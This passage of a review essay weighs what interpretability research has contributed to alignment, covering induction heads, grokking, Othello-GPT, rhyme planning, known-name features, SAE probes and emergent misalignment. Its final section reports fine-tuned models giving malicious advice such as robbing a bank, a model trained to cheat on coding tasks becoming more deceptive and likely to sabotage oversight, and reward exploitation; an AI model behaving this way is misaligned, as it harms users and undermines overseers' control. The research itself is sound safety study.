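The study of training may be the part of the induction heads work that is more relevant to alignment science. Olsson and colleagues linked a sudden change in what models could do to induction heads forming inside them. Alignment researchers would like to do the same for deception or the pursuit of hidden goals, ideally before the behaviour appears. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in their chapter on learning dynamics, which also discusses forecasting model behaviour and intervening in training. So far this work is an example for other interpretability researchers to follow, which counts as a contribution to method but not as uptake outside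 the field.

Stronger evidence would be a safety measure that someone designed differently because of research on induction heads. For example, a developer might want to stop a model from picking up harmful behaviour from examples in a prompt. In 2022, induction heads would have been the obvious part of the model to target. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that in a large model, suppressing them would have left much of the ability to learn from examples intact, and that function-vector heads would be a better target. The developer would still have to show that suppressing function-vector heads worked better than filtering out the prompts, and did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks.

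## Grokking and what reverse engineering added

Like the formation of induction heads, grokking is a sudden change during training that researchers have explained in unusual detail. A small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. These networks are relatively easy to interpret because they are tiny and their tasks have exact answers.

### Learning long after memorising

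In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tasks such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn its meaning only from the equations it saw. A network trained on half of all possible equations got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half before step 100,000, and took almost a million steps to master them.

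The researchers then varied the training conditions. When a network had barely enough data to generalise, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. They also plotted the output layer's weights and found that the numbers sometimes formed a circle in networks trained on addition, but they did not work out how the networks used the circle.

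### An algorithm that works like a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a neural network does addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The method resembles adding hours on a clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 means turning the hand 210 degrees and then another 240, for a total of 450 degrees. That is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3.

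The network's dial has 113 positions, and it uses several dials at once. On a dial with frequency *k*, adding one to a number turns the hand by *k*/113 of a full turn, so the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network first converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles. Its attention and MLP layers then combine these using the school formulas for adding angles:

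cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum of this term over its dials:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores highest. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies clearly separates it from the correct answer.

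The main network used five frequencies. A formula using only those five explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Deleting everything else from the scores reduced the loss (a measure of error) by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with other frequencies.

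### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its development with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

| Phase | Epochs | What changes in the network | Error on new sums |
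|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It learns the training answers without the five frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore built its general method gradually over thousands of epochs. The jump came at the end, when the memorised answers stopped interfering.

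The researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had examined the finished network. They also describe a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies, which requires knowing the algorithm but not the outcome. Even so, they write that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

Both measures can be calculated from the network's output scores alone. The researchers found out which pattern to look for by reading the weights, but anyone who had guessed the pattern could have done the same calculation. The total size of the weights also fell throughout circuit formation while the ordinary error stayed flat, so an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could have seen that something was changing, though not what. Nanda and colleagues credit the idea of hidden progress to Barak and colleagues, who in 2022 used a mathematical argument to define a progress measure for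 a different task.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another whose attention was fixed to give every token the same weight. The first learned the clock algorithm, and the second learned a different procedure, which they called Pizza.

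Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre itself. Using several circles helps: the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

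This weakness gave the researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. On a single circle, the scores should be:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Only the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as good support for the wrong explanation.

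The learned algorithm switched sharply as the researchers varied the strength of attention, and the switching point depended on the network's width. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Among the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones met the researchers' strict test for a circular arrangement. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm in place of these separate accounts.

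### Rival accounts of group operations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock account to groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as carrying out both.

In their account, the network stores each rearrangement as a matrix, *ρ*, and multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*. It then scores each possible answer *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adding up the diagonal:

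score of *c* = tr(*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

If *c* is correct, undoing it cancels the first two operations, and the score is at its maximum. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the main network, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and deleting the rest did not change the loss. Networks with different random starting points often used different matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

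Stander and colleagues gave a different account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A coset is a set of related operations, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place. A network could use cosets to narrow down the answer. For example, if one rearrangement moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined rearrangement must move the first object to fifth.

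Many of the usual checks cannot distinguish the two accounts. One of the two sets of matrices in the main network comes from a table of which object goes where, and the blocks contain the same information. The other set separates rearrangements made from an even number of swaps from those made from an odd number, and these two groups are also blocks. Both accounts therefore predict these patterns in the network's scores and predict that deleting everything else will do no harm. To choose between them, researchers have to show how the middle layer combines its inputs. Wu and colleagues later found both accounts incomplete.

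An explanation can pass difficult tests and still be wrong if other explanations would pass them too. Zhong and colleagues' comparison was more informative because their two formulas made different predictions for the same network.

Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism if they use the wrong tool. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies equally, while those trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

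Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that multiplication modulo a prime, with zero left out, is the same task as addition with the symbols renamed. They could see this without access to the network, and later researchers could have used it to decide where to look.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The strongest evidence that this work produced more than descriptions comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They asked why a network that already gets every training example right would switch to another method. During training with weight decay, the network reduces the sum of two terms:

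total loss = error on the training examples + (*α*/2) × (size of the weights)²

The network can lower its error by giving correct answers more confidently, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. In their theory, grokking happens when a network memorises the training data quickly and learns a general method slowly, but the general method is more efficient. Weight decay then shifts the network from memorisation to the general method.

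A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, whereas a general method already covers new examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the general method needs 1,000 units for any number of examples. Memorising then needs less weight until the dataset reaches 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size, after which the general method needs less.

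Varma and colleagues predicted two behaviours from this that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size. In semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of the two methods and improves late, but only to middling accuracy.

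To test for ungrokking, the researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then on subsets of them. Accuracy on the missing sums stayed high for larger subsets and fell sharply to almost zero for smaller ones. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn new skills, because the networks already got every example in the subset right. The theory also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, and the curves for different strengths were nearly identical. Ungrokking also appeared in other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks.

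Semi-grokking was harder to find. The researchers trained 200 networks, ten at each of twenty dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six clearly ended up semi-grokked, and one that they show in detail reached 83% accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which was also consistent with the networks settling entirely on one method, so a failure to find semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

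Ungrokking is a strong example of a confirmed prediction, particularly because the experiments found the predicted sharp threshold and showed that the strength of weight decay mattered little. However, the predictions and results appeared in the same paper, so readers have to trust the researchers about which came first. The critical dataset size was also less definite than the theory suggests. Networks reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples after ungrokking, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. They also acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

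Reverse engineering helped them reach the theory. They used the known algorithm to estimate how much of a network's score came from the general method, and they write that watching these estimates during training was "very useful" in forming their explanation. The earlier work had also shown that a general circuit exists and grows slowly.

But the theory does not depend on the details of the clock. Varma and colleagues did not work out how the networks memorise, and counted whatever the clock formula did not explain as memorisation. Their tests of ungrokking measured only accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had already suggested, in an appendix, that memorising becomes more complex as data grows while a general method does not, so their complexities must cross at some amount of data. Someone could have predicted ungrokking from this without knowing that the clock uses sines and cosines.

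### Explanations without reverse engineering

Other researchers explained much of grokking without working out what any circuit computed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how error depends on the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, error on the training examples typically falls and then stays low, while error on new examples falls and then rises. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data early, but generalises only after its weights have shrunk.

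Liu and colleagues used this picture to make networks grok on images, language and molecules, and to remove grokking from the arithmetic tasks. This was a practical success comparable to ungrokking, and it covered more kinds of data. Varma and colleagues consider the results consistent with their theory, but think that something other than large initial weights slows learning in the arithmetic tasks.

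Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation, that a network may first fit the data using the features it started with and learn better ones later. Their example was a two-layer network that grokked without weight decay, the case that Varma and colleagues leave open. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical methods that don't use neural networks. A complete explanation of grokking therefore cannot depend on attention heads or neurons.

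The counterfactual value of the internal work depends on the finding. Researchers would probably have taken much longer to find the clock algorithm without studying internals, but few people outside interpretability need to know how a small transformer adds. For the broad explanation, that training favours a general solution which takes longer to reach, the delay *T* was close to zero because several groups were developing versions of it at about the same time.

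Ungrokking is an intermediate case. Researchers had known about grokking for about two years without reporting ungrokking, even though the experiment needs only a trained network and a smaller dataset. The internal measurements may have brought the discovery forward by a year or more, but an explanation based on how efficiently a network memorises could have led to the same experiment at any time.

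### Forecasting sudden gains in capability

Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures partly for safety. They cite evidence that increasing a model's size by as little as 30% can suddenly lead it to exploit flaws in its reward. A developer who could see such behaviour forming might stop training before it appeared.

Grokking is a poor model for this in several ways. In the arithmetic tasks, it occurs only when data is limited. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network fresh examples at every training step, it improved on old and new examples together. Its error still fell suddenly several times, for example as it learned each digit of a five-digit sum, so abrupt learning can occur without grokking. Varma and colleagues add that their sharp transitions depend on having two clearly separate kinds of solution. They expect a realistic model to contain many kinds of circuit, with a wide range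 of speeds and efficiencies.

Scale is another obstacle. The clock-based measures apply to only one task and took a lot of manual work to develop. Nanda and colleagues said they were cautiously optimistic that researchers might use small models to decide what to measure in large ones, or find measures that work for any task.

Uptake is easiest to document within interpretability. Barez and colleagues give progress measures and internal precursors their own heading in their chapter on learning dynamics. The 2025 paper on a universal algorithm and the 2026 paper on multiplication both study modular arithmetic again. They refine the account of small networks, which is useful for checking methods, but neither predicts what a large model will do. So far, grokking research has given alignment science a good example of hidden progress and a theory with one impressive confirmed prediction, but it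 has not produced a warning system.

In a convincing test, researchers would track an internal measure during a large training run and use it to forecast when an ability will appear. They would then compare their error with that of colleagues who see only benchmark scores, ordinary loss and the overall size of the weights. The colleagues' forecasts would be hard to beat, because large models' loss often falls smoothly even while their scores on particular benchmarks jump.

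## Predictions from internals tested on behaviour

Researchers correctly predicted ungrokking in tiny arithmetic networks. They have also examined the internals of larger models and tested hypotheses about what they found against the models' behaviour. In work on the board game Othello and on rhyming verse, some researchers expected the opposite of what they found.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a model answers eight questions, some of them wrongly, and a researcher searches 1,000 internal features for one that is active exactly when the model is wrong. If the features switched on and off at random, each would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight answers, so about four would match by luck. The researcher could pick one of the four and write a convincing explanation of the model's errors. If the researcher instead named one feature first and then tested it on eight new questions,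 a perfect match would look the same when reported, but the chance of getting it by luck would be only 1 in 256.

Researchers can search far more than 1,000 features in a language model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn in *Position* (2026) that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

The easiest predictions to make are about interventions, such as how the output will change if researchers change a particular activation. Research on refusal has produced successful predictions of this kind. It is harder to predict how an unaltered model will behave on new inputs, and harder still to predict how a different model will behave. Joshi and colleagues explain that editing activations supports claims about the edit's average effect on the prompts tested, but does not establish that the same component will matter on other prompts.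 They cite circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed.

Alignment researchers mostly want predictions about new inputs and new models. Black-box researchers can often make these predictions too, since anyone can test a model on new inputs. Only people who work with internals can predict the effect of editing an activation, but few people outside interpretability need to know it. Predictions about ordinary behaviour that require internal evidence would be the most valuable, but they are rare.

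### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It could not have memorised the games in the test, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

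Li and colleagues suspected that the network represented the state of the board. They trained linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were wrong more than 20% of the time, while non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the network's top-ranked moves were legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 that could not.

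This seemed to be evidence against the idea that models store concepts as directions, which most interpretability tools assume. A powerful probe can mislead, however, because it may work out the answer itself from simpler information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is that player's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let *s* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

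colour = *m* × *s*

A linear probe can read *m* directly and can add *m* and *s*, but it cannot recover the colour, which requires multiplying them.

| Method of reading the board | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
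| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Changing the model's representation of the board also became simpler. Adding one vector at each layer to change a disc's owner cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 in 1,000 test cases, about as well as the earlier method did. The researchers also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, and this cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

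According to Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, predicted the linear result when he discussed the original paper with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote it. Olah thought the non-linear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear. Disagreement between two experts is good evidence that the result was surprising. The evidence for the prediction itself is weaker, because Nanda heard about the discussion second-hand and reported it after he knew the answer. Nanda also favoured a linear representation, but he found the right one by exploring. He noticed neurons that were active on every other move, and had his main results after about 20 hours of work.

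Nanda and colleagues also report an expectation that failed. If the network uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves, it should compute the board in an earlier layer than the legal moves. In the second half of the game, however, it often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Perhaps simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so the network had not stopped using it.

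The finding has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the same kind of linear probe was 90.8% accurate in the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the last. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, some developed after 2022, on the game. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

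A researcher who saw only the network's moves could have predicted that it tracks the board. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games and inferred from its moves alone that it seemed to track the board. But the moves could not have shown whether the representation was linear. That question matters mainly to people who build probes and steering vectors, so the benefit to alignment is better grounds for trusting those tools. Nanda calls the result moderate evidence that models in general represent features linearly, and warns that a board game is far simpler than language.

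### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might choose a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked this way. They expected to find two parallel processes at the last word, one choosing a word that made sense and the other a word that rhymed. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

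Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. This suggested that the model planned the rhyme and then wrote towards it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They repeated the second test on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

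The edits changed the ending only when the researchers made them at the line break, where the features were naturally active. This timing is stronger evidence for planning than the changed ending, because a feature for "green" might make the word more likely wherever researchers add it. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line so that they led up to "habit". However, the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have failed to detect the plan.

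The researchers began with an expectation that turned out to be wrong, not with a prediction made from the model's internals. They formed the planning hypothesis after seeing the features, then tested it with interventions that could have failed. Readers know about the original expectation only because Anthropic mentioned it afterwards, although researchers have little reason to invent a mistake. The mistake is also some evidence that the result was surprising.

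The poems alone would not have shown whether the model planned its rhymes. Black-box researchers might have suspected planning, since a line that ends in a sensible rhyme often seems to lead up to it, but a model that improvised well could produce the same text. Later research needed internals too, but *What's the Plan?* proposes "much simpler techniques" for studying them that are easy to apply to many models. It reports that steering can change the rhyme a model produces or its answer to a question. The original tools were therefore most useful for suggesting the hypothesis, which other researchers could then check with less effort.

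### Known and unknown names

The features for familiar and unfamiliar names led to predictions about interventions, new inputs and new models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every SAE feature:

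score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To avoid features that worked only for one type, such as films, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player's name.

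The researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had hypothesised, features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and features for known names less often. This was not very surprising, because the researchers had selected features that separated known from unknown names and had already seen them work on songs. A researcher without access to the models' internals would also have predicted that the models knew little about the new songs. The test mainly checks that the features do not depend on the names used to find them.

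The prediction about the chat model was bolder because the SAEs came from the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues hypothesised that the chat model had learned to use the same features to determine whether to answer. They asked the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. They also strengthened ten randomly chosen features for comparison.

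These results are evidence that the base model's features still mattered after further training, which would have been hard to predict from behaviour alone. However, the chat model is closely related to the base model, and the edits were very strong, about twice the size of the activations. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly in the smallest model, although it did lead the model to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown.

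Anthropic later found a similar mechanism in Claude. By default, a circuit makes the model respond that it lacks information, and features for known names suppress this circuit. When researchers activated features for known answers, Claude consistently claimed that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played chess. This finding makes it less likely that the mechanism is peculiar to Gemma. However, Anthropic's researchers knew of the earlier work, and they do not describe their result as a test of a prediction from it.

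Anthropic also used the mechanism to explain some false answers given without any editing. When a name activates the known-name feature but Claude has no other information about the person, the feature may suppress the default refusal and lead Claude to make up an answer. If so, false answers should be especially common for half-familiar names, which anyone could test by asking Claude about people of varying fame. Researchers could register expected error rates for a list of names and ask colleagues with only black-box access to forecast the same rates. Those colleagues might do just as well by analogy with people, who also make up answers about names they half remember.

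Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that could predict a false answer before the model gave it. In a small Gemma chat model, the best feature distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 73.2%, where guessing scores 50%. It was also active on news reports about unknown causes and undisclosed details. The score is modest, and a black-box method might match it, such as asking each question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Asking the model directly is unlikely to work as well. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

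### A failed prediction about new data

A probe is useful for safety only if it keeps working on data unlike its training examples. Suppose researchers train a lie detector on trivia questions, where the false answers happen to be shorter. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, so it may learn to detect short answers and fail on business emails. A sparse probe built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses only a few features, which people can inspect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected an interpretable classifier to be more robust, so it predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary ones.

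The team's prediction about probes mostly failed, and its results were similarly poor when it used SAEs for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In the later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Like most predictions in this field, the one about probes was reported after the test. Selective reporting is less of a worry here, because the team had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to prefer success.

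The failure would have surprised people who thought SAE features were close to the concepts a model uses. Someone who expected ordinary machine learning to do better whenever labelled examples are available would have predicted it without looking inside a model. Both of the methods compared were white-box, so the result is not evidence against probes in general.

A failed prediction can be as informative as a successful one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team thought there was a 60% chance that SAE features make classifiers more robust. If the features do help, a test has an 80% chance of finding better generalisation, and if they don't, it has a 30% chance of finding it by accident. A success would multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3 and raise the team's confidence from 60% to 80%. A failure would multiply the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.7 and lower the team's confidence to 30%, which is a larger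 change.

The failure also contributed to the team's decision to cut back its SAE work. The team doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence by measuring reconstruction error. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team now recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead of using SAEs.

It is less clear which assumption was wrong. The features may have poorly captured the model's concepts, in which case better features could still produce more robust classifiers. Or the features may have been good, but interpretability may not make a classifier more robust. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues favours the first explanation. They tried to predict when language models would make errors on unfamiliar kinds of input, and features shown to play a causal role in the model's behaviour worked better than features chosen without regard to causation. If that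 holds more widely, researchers should test whether a model uses a feature before building a classifier on it.

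## Internal explanations of behaviour first seen from outside

Researchers usually discover a model's bad behaviour by reading its outputs, then look inside the model for the cause. They can also investigate the cause with black-box methods. Enough information is public about four cases from 2025 to compare what the two approaches contributed.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says the researchers found it by accident. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code with an educational purpose. The effect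 therefore depended on both the insecure code and what it implied about whoever was supplying it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) began with more experiments of the same kind. The researchers generated incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. All the resulting models were broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This is evidence against the explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, because this version had much less safety training to erode.

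The written reasoning of other models suggested a different explanation. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. The retrained versions sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions).

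### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o by training an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned model. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

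The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. On their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and these characters also behave badly in other situations.

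Black-box work had already suggested much of this. The personas' names appeared explicitly in the o3-mini transcripts, and Li and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues refer vaguely to a "malicious persona". That reference, however, is in a journal version published after the OpenAI paper. The internal work added a causal test, which mattered because a character's name in the written reasoning might have had no effect on the answer. Changing the feature changed the behaviour in both directions.

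The toxic persona feature may also have provided an earlier warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect answers into datasets of 6,000 examples. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. The models began to misbehave only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test.

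A better black-box test might have closed this gap. Li and colleagues found that misaligned models behave worst on prompts that resemble their training data, so a test using such prompts could be more sensitive than 44 general questions. Other black-box tests did show that the cheating model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the researchers had used nine of those misaligned models to rank the features, so the test was not fully independent.

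Correcting the misbehaviour did not require any knowledge of internals. Thirty-five steps of further training on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated it, although *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses SAE features to prevent it during training. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of studying representations, which are also white-box methods. They acknowledge that the case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could reproduce it at will.

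### A shared direction that did not transfer

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a single direction behind the misbehaviour. They extracted one from each misaligned model by comparing average activations, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was mostly above 0.8 for models trained on different bad datasets, which suggested that they shared one mechanism.

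Li and colleagues showed that this agreement depends on the datasets. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. A safety team that assumed one direction would work for every dataset could therefore have made its model more misaligned.

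In a black-box experiment, the same researchers changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they turned medical advice into functions that return the advice, and insecure code into conversations about code. The resulting misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. To test this, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and later misbehaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closer prompts always produced the worse answers. They compared averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers would be harder to predict. Even so, the method predicts before fine-tuning how a model will behave afterwards,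 which alignment researchers badly want to do. It uses the model's internals only to measure how similar two texts are, and a program that compares the texts themselves might do as well.

Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation, because models that they had told to act evil did not show the same pattern. The correlation for those models averaged close to zero (−0.08), but individual models differed widely, with −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Google's Gemma. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model could acquire a bad character and still adopt it mainly on prompts like those it was trained on.

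Later work supports parts of the persona account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model it examined, though most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) claims to extract the relevant part of the activation space without first training a misaligned model. If that holds up, the persona would be more than an after-the-fact description of misalignment.

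Other internal signs have been less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model a second time. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes. This turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones. The study used only one model, but anyone who wants to use such a sign to detect misalignment would need to explain why it disappeared.

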